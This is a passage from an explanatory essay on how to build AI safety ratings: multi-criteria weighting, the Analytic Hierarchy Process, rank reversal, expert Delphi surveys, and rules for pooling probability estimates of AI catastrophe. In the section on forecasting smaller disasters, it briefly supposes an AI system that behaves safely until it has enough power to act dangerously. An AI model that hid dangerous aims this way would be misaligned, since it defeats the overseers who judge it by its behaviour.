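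All but a couple of the researchers had similar views on relative importance. Regulated fleets were rated as having the most benefits and the least harm, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership and clearly ahead of unregulated cars. Dubljevic and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback between surveys may have affected the later scores, so the agreement probably doesn't reflect 19 independent opinions.

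The weights are hard to interpret as exchange rates. The list includes "harms of vehicle related mortality" without stating a range of deaths. A researcher who gave this impact a high weight may have meant that road deaths are terrible, or that the four policies would lead to very different numbers of deaths. Some impacts also overlap, since the list includes injuries to other people as a harm and fewer pedestrian injuries and deaths as a benefit.

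To compare the policies, Dubljevic and colleagues combined each researcher's scores with that researcher's own weights and totalled the harms and the benefits separately. They call this "problematic" because the researchers had weighted harms and benefits together, and the analysis normalised those weights to add up to 1. But they argue it may not be wrong, since it may implicitly show how much each researcher values the eight benefits against the 13 harms. Regulated fleets had both the highest total benefits and the lowest total harms, so they would rank first however the two totals were weighed against each other.

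The present system was at a disadvantage because the survey treated it as the baseline and assumed that it had no benefits, although Dubljevic and colleagues themselves mention the "joy of driving" as a reason people will keep ordinary cars.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process in the 1970s. It is now the most prominent method in the field, ranking first on all six measures of visibility and use in *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*. The paper suggests that branding may explain part of its popularity.

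Raters compare two criteria at a time. A score of 1 means that the two are equally important, and 9 means that one is extremely more important than the other. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. A rater might fill in this matrix:

| | Catastrophe preparation | Everyday harms | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe preparation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyday harms | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Disclosure | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

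These answers don't quite fit together. If catastrophe preparation is three times as important as everyday harms, and everyday harms twice as important as disclosure, the top right cell should be 6 instead of 5. The method looks for the weights that fit the whole matrix best. It takes them from the principal eigenvector, which is the set of weights *w* that solves

*A* × *w* = λmax × *w*,

where *A* is the matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. Here the weights are 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122, and λmax is 3.004.

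With *n* criteria and perfectly consistent answers, λmax equals *n*. The consistency index is (λmax − *n*)/(*n* − 1). The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index for random matrices of the same size. By convention, the rater should reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.1. The ratio in this example is about 0.003. It would have been about 0.3 if the rater had called catastrophe preparation and disclosure equally important and kept the other two answers.

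Svoboda and Lande (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, followed these steps with a group of seven expert characters played by the language model GPT-4. The task was to protect a company's data centre from social engineering, in which attackers trick staff into helping them. The characters proposed criteria, voted on which to keep and compared them in pairs. They also compared five possible protective measures on each of 21 narrower criteria, which produced 147 matrices, one per character for each criterion.

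Svoboda and Lande used a common shortcut instead of computing the eigenvector. They divided each entry by the sum of its column and then averaged each row. In the example above, both methods give the same weights to three decimal places, but the difference grows when answers are less consistent.

Svoboda and Lande combined the seven characters' matrices by taking the geometric mean of each cell, which is the seventh root of the product of the seven answers. They say an arithmetic mean should give a similar matrix, but this holds only if the raters roughly agree. Suppose one rater says catastrophe preparation is three times as important as everyday harms, and another says the opposite. The arithmetic mean of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67 in both directions, so each criterion would be rated more important than the other. The geometric mean is 1, which rates them as equally important.

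The consistency ratio was well below 0.1, which Svoboda and Lande took as a sign that the characters' judgements were reliably coherent. This is weak evidence for a group, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the raters agree or whether any of them is right. If one rater fills in the matrix above and another reverses every answer, the geometric means of their answers are all 1, the consistency ratio is zero and the criteria get equal weights, even though the raters disagree about everything.

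The method has two further drawbacks for safety ratings. People who use it usually ask about importance without stating a range, as Svoboda and Lande did. It also needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* criteria. That is 15 for the six domains of the AI Safety Index, but 2,080 for SaferAI's 65 criteria unless the publisher first sorts them into groups.

### Rank reversal

In 1983 the operational researchers Valerie Belton and Tony Gear found a more serious problem. In the original Analytic Hierarchy Process, adding a system could change the order of two others. The table below recasts their example, which has three equally weighted criteria, as a comparison of AI systems. The last row is an exact copy of system E.

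| System | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall, without the copy | Overall, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of E | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Adding a copy of E moves E from slightly ahead of D to well behind it, although neither system has changed. The method divides each score by the total for its criterion. On criterion 1, the copy raises the total from 11 to 20, so E's share falls from 0.82 to 0.45. On criterion 2, where D is strong, the total rises only from 11 to 12, so D keeps most of its advantage.

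Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of by the total. E would then lead D by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the copy. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that this method also fails when an added system raises the highest score on a criterion. A system twice as good as E on criterion 1 would halve E's score on that criterion and put D ahead by 0.65 to 0.54.

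They also argued that some reversals are legitimate, because the value of an option can depend on what else is available. For example, a shopper may lose interest in a hat after learning that everyone else has one. The argument is reasonable for hats but seems weak for safety ratings, because another company copying E's safeguards does not change whether they would stop an attack.

The American decision analyst James Dyer argued in 1990 that the trouble comes from setting weights without reference to the scales. Adding a system changes what one unit on each criterion stands for, so the weights should change as well. One version of Saaty's method scores each option against fixed standards, so adding an option cannot affect the others. SaferAI's seven defined levels have the same advantage, but a publisher loses it by rescaling every criterion to the year's best and worst companies.

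### Rules that limit compensation

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one criterion can offset any low score on another. Suppose an uneven system scores 4 on one criterion and 0.5 on another, while an even system scores 2 on both. Which system ranks higher depends on the rule used to combine the scores.

| Rule | Uneven system (4, 0.5) | Even system (2, 2) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.25 | 2.00 | Uneven |
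| Geometric mean | 1.41 | 2.00 | Even |
| Worst score | 0.5 | 2 | Even |
| Arithmetic mean, with a minimum of 1 on each criterion | Excluded | 2.00 | Even |
| Strict priority for the first criterion | 4 | 2 | Uneven |
| Strict priority for the second criterion | 0.5 | 2 | Even |

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. With unequal weights, it is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. The effect of a change in a score depends on the percentage change, not the number of points. With equal weights, halving one score cancels out doubling the other, so (4, 0.5) and (2, 1) are equally good. The lower a score falls, the more the other must rise to make up for losing another point.

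The rule needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 4 to every score in the example makes the two systems tie at 6, and adding more puts the uneven system ahead, although such a shift should not affect the ranking on an ordinary cardinal scale. A zero on any criterion also makes the overall score zero, whatever the other scores are. If an F counted as 0, a geometric mean of the domain grades in the Summer 2026 Index would give zero to all six companies with an F for Existential Safety, and so could not rank them against each other.

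Ranking by the worst score allows no compensation. A publisher might want this when an attacker needs to break only one of several safeguards. But a company with one bad score and five excellent ones gets the same result as a company that is bad at everything, so neither has much reason to improve anything except its weakest area.

Minimum standards exclude unacceptable systems before any adding up. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* recommends this for values such as dignity, justice and privacy. Its hospital example shows how much depends on where the minimum lies. The accurate system scores 4 for accuracy and 2 each for privacy and fairness, and the private system scores 3, 4 and 4. If privacy and fairness share the remaining weight equally, the accurate system wins once accuracy has more than two thirds of the total. A minimum of 3 for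 privacy would exclude it whatever the weights, and a minimum of 2 would have no effect. The example sets no minimum, and in the emergency department the accurate system wins by 3.4 to 3.3. (A later section covers minimum standards for catastrophic risk.)

Under strict priority, the publisher compares systems on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. A lead of a hundredth of a point on the first criterion outweighs any difference on the others, which is hard to defend when the scores contain errors of several tenths. The rule makes more sense when systems are scored in a few broad levels, because ties are then common.

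Outranking methods compare systems in pairs. *A Strong Sustainability Paradigm Based Analytical Hierarchy Process (SSP-AHP) Method* (2023) notes that the two main families, ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, allow little compensation between criteria. In a typical ELECTRE rule, system G outranks system H if the criteria on which G is at least as good have enough combined weight, say 0.6, and H does not lead G on any criterion by more than a fixed amount, called the veto threshold.

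Suppose catastrophe preparation has a weight of 0.3 and three other criteria share the remaining 0.7. G scores 8 on each of those three and 1 on catastrophe preparation, while H scores 6 on each of the three and 5 on catastrophe preparation. G has the higher weighted sum, 5.9 to 5.7. The criteria on which G leads also carry enough weight for it to outrank H, but a veto threshold of 3 points prevents this because H leads by 4 on catastrophe preparation. H doesn't outrank G either, because the only criterion on which it leads has a weight of 0.3. The method therefore leaves the two unranked, which may be accurate but is a problem for a publisher that has promised a league table.

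Weights here work like the number of votes each criterion gets, rather than exchange rates between points, so a publisher cannot simply reuse its swing weights. These pairwise comparisons can also produce cycles, as majority voting between raters can.

### Five methods on ten medical models

In the journal *Array*, Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) applied five methods to a scenario in which a medical institution has to rank ten simulated AI diagnostic tools on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They used four sets of weights for different situations and tested how changes in the weights affected the rankings. The methods were the weighted sum, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, PROMETHEE and two based on distance, TOPSIS and VIKOR. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) explains that TOPSIS treats each option as a point in space alongside an ideal option and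 a worst one, and that VIKOR identifies the compromise closest to the ideal.

A comparison like this can help show whether a ranking depends on the method, but agreement among the five methods is not five independent confirmations. The Analytic Hierarchy Process usually ends in a weighted sum, so it should often give results similar to the weighted-sum method's if both start from the same scores and weights. With simulated tools, there is also no outside fact, such as the number of patients harmed, to show which method gave the best ranking.

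The methods can disagree even on a very small problem. In the invented case with equal weights, measuring distances on the original scale, as in TOPSIS, gives the order B, C, A, the same as the weighted sum. The simplest version of PROMETHEE counts only which system is better on each criterion, not by how much. The systems rank A, B, C on everyday harms and C, B, A on catastrophe preparation, so all three tie. A publisher therefore has to choose a method based on what its scores mean and how much compensation it wants to allow, and taking a vote among the five methods would only hide that choice.

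### What an average of disputed weights means

Suppose the parent and the biosecurity specialist from the first section put weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on everyday harms. The average is 0.5, which puts B first in the invented case. The parent would have chosen A and the specialist would have chosen C, but both rank B second, so B looks like a sensible compromise.

If everyone accepts the same scores and uses a weighted sum, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging everyone's overall scores. The combined ranking therefore never places one system above another that every rater thinks is better. But how much influence each person has is a convention. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 gives equal influence to someone whose life is at stake and someone with a passing interest.

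The choice of average can also change the ranking. If two people put weights of 0.85 and 0.45 on everyday harms, the arithmetic mean is 0.65 and B comes first. Expressed as exchange rates, their weights are about 5.7 to 1 and 0.8 to 1. The geometric mean of these rates, which the Analytic Hierarchy Process would use, corresponds to a weight of 0.68, and A comes first. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* acknowledges that no neutral rule can decide which weighting is correct.

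People also need some reason to accept a compromise. *Combining A4R and MCDA in Priority Setting for Health* describes a standard criticism of multi-criteria methods, that they take too little account of whether the resulting decisions are legitimate. It suggests adding four conditions from work on fair health spending: publicity, relevance, revisability and enforcement. For a safety rating, this could mean publishing the weights with reasons that the affected groups would recognise as relevant, letting companies and the public challenge them, and having someone make sure that this happens. An average of seven experts' private weights would meet none of these conditions.

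Averaging can produce stranger results when raters disagree about the scores as well as the weights. Suppose two raters compare systems J and N, and both give N a 6 on everyday harms and a 6 on catastrophe preparation.

| | Weight on everyday harms | J's scores (everyday harms, catastrophe preparation) | J overall | N overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 8, 2 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.1 | 2, 8 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
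| Averages of weights and scores | 0.5 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Both raters prefer J, but the averages favour N. Each rater likes J for a strength that the other thinks it lacks. If their scores are equally good estimates of the facts, J is probably mediocre on both criteria and N may deserve to win. If the publisher wants a settlement, it will struggle to explain why the system that both raters preferred came second. The same thing could happen if a publisher takes its scores from experts and its weights from the public, as the third section suggested, because some of the public will disagree with the experts' scores.

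Weights can also contain hidden estimates. Suppose the parent and the specialist both care equally about every life and agree that raising the everyday harms score from the bottom of its scale to the top would save 1,000 lives. The parent thinks the same improvement in catastrophe preparation would save 100 lives on average, and the specialist thinks it would save 10,000. The parent's weight on everyday harms should then be about 0.91, and the specialist's about 0.09. Averaging these weights gives 0.5, which treats their different estimates as different priorities. Averaging the estimates instead gives 5,050 lives, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.17 on everyday harms and ranks C first instead of B.

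## Estimating the probability of catastrophes without precedent

The parent and the specialist in the last example disagreed by a factor of 100 about how many lives better preparation for catastrophes would save. Real estimates of the danger from AI can differ by more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people, divided into a worried group and a sceptical group. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%.

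A catastrophe without precedent is a tail risk, meaning a very large harm whose probability is very low or unknown. Nobody can check an estimate of such a risk, at least not in time for the answer to be useful. By contrast, outsiders can compare a panel's grades for disclosure with what companies have published, and they can rerun a benchmark.

### Zero events and fallible arguments

Engineers often estimate the probability of an accident by counting past accidents. For an unprecedented catastrophe the count is zero, which is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. AI has not killed a million people in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the chance of four such years would be 5% even if *p* were 53%. By the same standard, ruling out a *p* of 0.1% would take nearly 3,000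 years without a catastrophe. AI systems also change quickly, so uneventful years with weak systems are poor evidence about stronger ones.

Without a record of past cases, people have to reason about how a catastrophe would happen. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The first test went ahead in 1945.

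That calculation was right, but weapons designers have made serious mistakes in others. In 1954 the American bomb Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about six, because they wrongly assumed that one of its lithium isotopes would add almost nothing to the explosion.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The probability of a catastrophe, given an argument that it is unlikely, is

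P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose the argument gives a probability of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that it is flawed, and in that case the probability is one in a thousand. The total is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the chance of a flaw.

High estimates are much less sensitive to this. If the argument gives 30%, a 1% chance of a flaw leaves the total between 29.7% and 30.7%. But the formula does not justify raising every low estimate, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone could give an invalid proof that a chess program will not end the world, and the probability of that catastrophe would remain tiny after a critic found the mistake.

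### The MIT study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 272 experts from 37 countries estimated such probabilities. The study used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The 24 risks ranged from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. "Substantial" harm included 1 to 99 deaths or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparable harm that has no natural unit, such as a global collapse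 of democracy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

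| Risk | Catastrophic, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophic, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, the probability for AI pursuing its own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also note that the highest probabilities had the most room to fall, so a large drop does not prove that a risk is easy to reduce.

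The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the average and are much narrower than the spread of individual answers. 120 panellists claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them gave an estimate, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than the average itself. Since nobody can answer below zero, many answers must have been low and a smaller number very high. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents.

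The figures also depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which covers both human extinction and an economic loss of $101 billion with no deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, calls a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. But the frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite for this are American guidelines for dams, where a failure usually means a flood and deaths. Experts who had a large financial loss in mind were estimating a different kind of risk from the one those guidelines cover.

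The 24 probabilities should not be added together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the experts were mostly thinking of the same few catastrophes, that chance could be close to the highest single figure, 21.5%. Some overlap is certain, since an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability. Koessler and Schuett encourage AI companies to try cross-impact analysis, which could help because experts judge how the events affect one another's likelihood.

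The choice of panel probably pushed the estimates upwards. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no known forecasting record, some volunteered, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. People who choose to work on a danger are likely to think it serious. Because the experts rated different risks, each risk had a different panel, which weakens comparisons between risks. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. Where the organisers could track invitations, 20% of those invited completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

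All the experts could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the panel chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have cared about things the severity scale missed, or that some risks outside their field may have been more prominent in their minds.

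### Forecasters and experts

Forecasters with good records tend to give much lower probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

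According to the online reference work Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. If the groups had disagreed only because one knew facts that the other lacked, the debate should have brought them closer together.

Their accuracy since then has not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave a 25% probability to the score that language models reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while superforecasters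 gave it 7.2%. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, the figures were 21.4% and 9.3%.

The harm in the Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys is more clearly defined than "catastrophic" was in the MIT study. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the event is a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts them with the 25% chance of disaster given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

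The estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is about 70 times lower than the MIT panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Much of this gap may come from the definitions, since 10% of the world's population is over 800 million people and the MIT threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion. But definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement in the field. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

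Estimates can also be low for different reasons. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that forecasters may expect governments to regulate AI before a disaster happens, in which case a low number is no argument against regulation. Conditional questions can separate these reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert thought it would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving laboratory problems with viruses. People can observe whether AI has reached these benchmarks even if the epidemic never happens.

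In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) combines weekly estimates from several models, each of which searches the web and gives its reasons. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates are close to those of the institute's expert panel, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the models can read the experts' published estimates.

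### Pooling four estimates

Suppose four raters put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 30%. A publisher that wants one number can take the mean or the median. It can also convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back. For *n* raters, the pooled odds are

[ *p*1/(1 − *p*1) × … × *pn*/(1 − *pn*) ]^(1/*n*).

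The table also shows what happens if the publisher drops the highest estimate or if the most sceptical rater becomes 100 times more sceptical.

| Rule | All four estimates | Without the 30% | With 0.0001% in place of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8% | 0.37% | 7.8% |
| Median | 0.55% | 0.10% | 0.55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.45% | 0.10% | 0.14% |

The mean is right if exactly one of the four raters has the correct model of the world and the publisher has no idea which one. There is then a one in four chance that the probability is 30%, which alone contributes 7.5 percentage points to the mean. The mean also ensures that if each rater's probabilities for separate kinds of catastrophe add up to that rater's total, the pooled probabilities add up to the pooled total. Its weakness is that a single rater with a high estimate nearly determines the result, while one with a very low estimate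 can hardly affect it.

As with grades, the median suits a panel in which some extreme answers may be careless or strategic, but it discards a warning from a well-informed minority. The median here would stay at 0.55% even if the highest estimate rose from 30% to 90%. With an even number of raters, the median also depends on how the two middle estimates are combined. Their arithmetic mean is 0.55%, but their geometric mean is 0.32%.

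The geometric mean of odds treats differences between estimates as ratios, so a move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 1% to 10%. This makes sense if the raters have roughly the same information and their errors multiply or divide the odds. However, if one rater answers exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the raters update on new evidence before the publisher pools their estimates or the publisher updates the pooled estimate. Suppose an incident occurs that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and all four raters accept this. Each should multiply their odds by ten. The pooled probability is then 4.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 23% and pooling first gives 46%.

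The right rule depends on whether the four raters hold rival theories, read the same evidence with some random error, or might be trying to distort the result, and a panel may contain some of each. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between published studies. The MIT figures from Saeri and colleagues are averages, while the figures above from the persuasion tournament are medians. The MIT figures would probably be lower as medians too.

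### Weighting raters by test questions

Another approach is to give more weight to raters who have estimated their own uncertainty accurately. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out the best-known method. Alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert's uncertainty is accurate, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

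The calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern. With *N* test questions, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least

2*N* × Σ over the four ranges *i* of [ *si* × ln(*si*/*pi*) ],

where *si* is the share of true values that fell in a range and *pi* is the expected share. For 20 questions, three experts might score as follows:

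| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Expert 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Experts 2 and 3 are overconfident because too many true values fall outside their ranges. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score that rewards narrow ranges. Otherwise, an expert could do well by giving very wide ones. Experts below a chosen calibration cut-off get no weight. The pooled result is a weighted mean.

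Weighting the four estimates this way could change the result a great deal. Suppose all four raters have the same information score. If the rater who said 30% has a calibration score of 0.10 and the others have 1.00, the weighted mean is 1.3%. If that rater has 1.00 and the others have 0.10, it is 23%.

But the organisers choose the test questions, and different questions may favour different people. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely by forecasting geopolitical events. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. A test on AI progress would therefore shift weight towards people such as Amodei, while a test on geopolitics might shift it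 back. Forecasting how capable AI will become is also a different task from forecasting whether people will keep control of it.

Test questions are even less useful for very small probabilities. If a rater gives each of 100 independent events a 0.01% chance and none of them happens, the rater will look accurate, even though there would be a 37% chance of the same outcome if the true probability of each event were 1%. A rater who can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance may also be unable to tell 0.01% from 1%.

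AI models could answer far more test questions than human experts, but they have the same difficulty with unfamiliar ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It treats how fast this skill declines on other kinds of questions as an open problem. In a test about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions.

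Harford sees some promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, such as a loss of a thousand lives, because these disasters happen often enough to be observed and might be informative about larger ones. Extrapolating from them would work best if large disasters were bigger versions of small ones, and less well for a catastrophe with a cause of its own, such as an AI system that behaved safely until it had enough power to act dangerously.

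### False precision and implied weights

Some critics think nobody should use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that people trust percentages because a tested method usually lies behind them, but no such method lies behind these. They note that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

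A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal objects to "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk" and asks analysts to examine the steps that would lead to a disaster. It also criticises the focus on extinction, citing a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, but an estimate of extinction risk alone would leave it out.

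In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless". That seems too strong as a general conclusion, since forecasters have learned something from questions about AI that did have answers. But it is a fair description of anyone who treats 7.8% as a measurement when the four raters' estimates behind it range from 0.01% to 30%. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, accepts such percentages if readers understand them as degrees of subjective confidence.

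The usual reply is that a publisher cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate. A ranking that leaves catastrophes out gives them a weight of zero, and one that weights catastrophe preparation and everyday harms equally still implies an estimate of how much preparation lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, as in the example of the parent and the specialist, that moving from the bottom to the top of the everyday harms scale would save 1,000 lives, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Equal weights are then correct only if moving from the bottom to the top of the catastrophe preparation scale would lower the probability of a catastrophe by one in 100,000.

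This reply can make the question easier, although it does not make the estimates more accurate. Raters only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If better preparation would halve the risk, the threshold is 0.002%. All four estimates are above it, so all four raters should want catastrophe preparation to count for more than everyday harms, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 3,000. If preparation removed less than a tenth of the risk, they would no longer agree, because the rater who said 0.01% would want it to count for less.

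## Putting catastrophic risk and everyday harm in one score

The four raters could agree on which criterion deserved more weight because all their estimates were above the threshold. When estimates fall on both sides, the result can depend entirely on how the publisher pools them.

Suppose the same estimates (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 30%) are of the probability *p* that one system, V, causes a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units. V also causes 2 units of everyday harm. Its competitor, system U, causes 10 units of everyday harm and has no tail risk. The expected harm is 10 for U and 2 + 1,000*p* for V.

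| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | V's expected harm | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8% | 80 | U |
| Median | 0.55% | 7.5 | V |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.45% | 6.5 | V |

V is safer than U if *p* is below 0.8%. The estimates and the harms are the same in every row, so the pooling rule alone determines which system ranks first. The raters' own estimates put V's expected harm at 2.1, 3, 12 and 302, so a vote would tie, with two raters calling V safer and two calling U safer.

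The pooling rule matters less if the possible loss is larger. If the loss is above 80,000 units, even the most sceptical rater would consider U safer. But everyday harm then hardly affects the score. With a loss of 80,000 and the mean probability, V's expected harm is more than 6,000, and removing all of its everyday harm would lower that by only 2.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

Letter grades have the opposite problem, because the scale limits how much a catastrophe can count. In the AI Safety Index, an A+ is worth 4.3 points, so if all six domains have equal weight, the difference between an F and an A+ in Existential Safety is worth 0.72 points overall. Suppose one company's systems were a thousand times as likely as another's to cause a catastrophe, and the reviewers gave the two companies an F and an A+ in that domain. The first company could still match the second overall by scoring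 0.86 points higher in each of the other five domains, which is less than one letter grade. Some of those points could come from disclosures, such as publishing system prompts.

In practice, the reviewers use only the bottom of the scale in this domain, and six of the nine companies have an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers noted that Meta had started to engage with frontier risks, while the institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Both companies got an F. A company that already has an F also can't be graded any lower in this domain if it releases a system ten times as dangerous with no better precautions. Grades in this domain measure preparation rather than risk, so a limited scale makes sense, but it becomes a problem when those grades are averaged with grades for everyday harm.

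A publisher could make each letter grade stand for a tenfold difference in expected harm. The grades would then cover a wider range of risks, but averaging them would count every tenfold change equally, however much harm it involved. Suppose V's expected loss from a catastrophe fell from 78 to 7.8 while its everyday harm rose from 2 to 20. Its total expected harm would fall from 80 to about 28, but its average grade on two equally weighted criteria would stay the same.

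### Risk matrices

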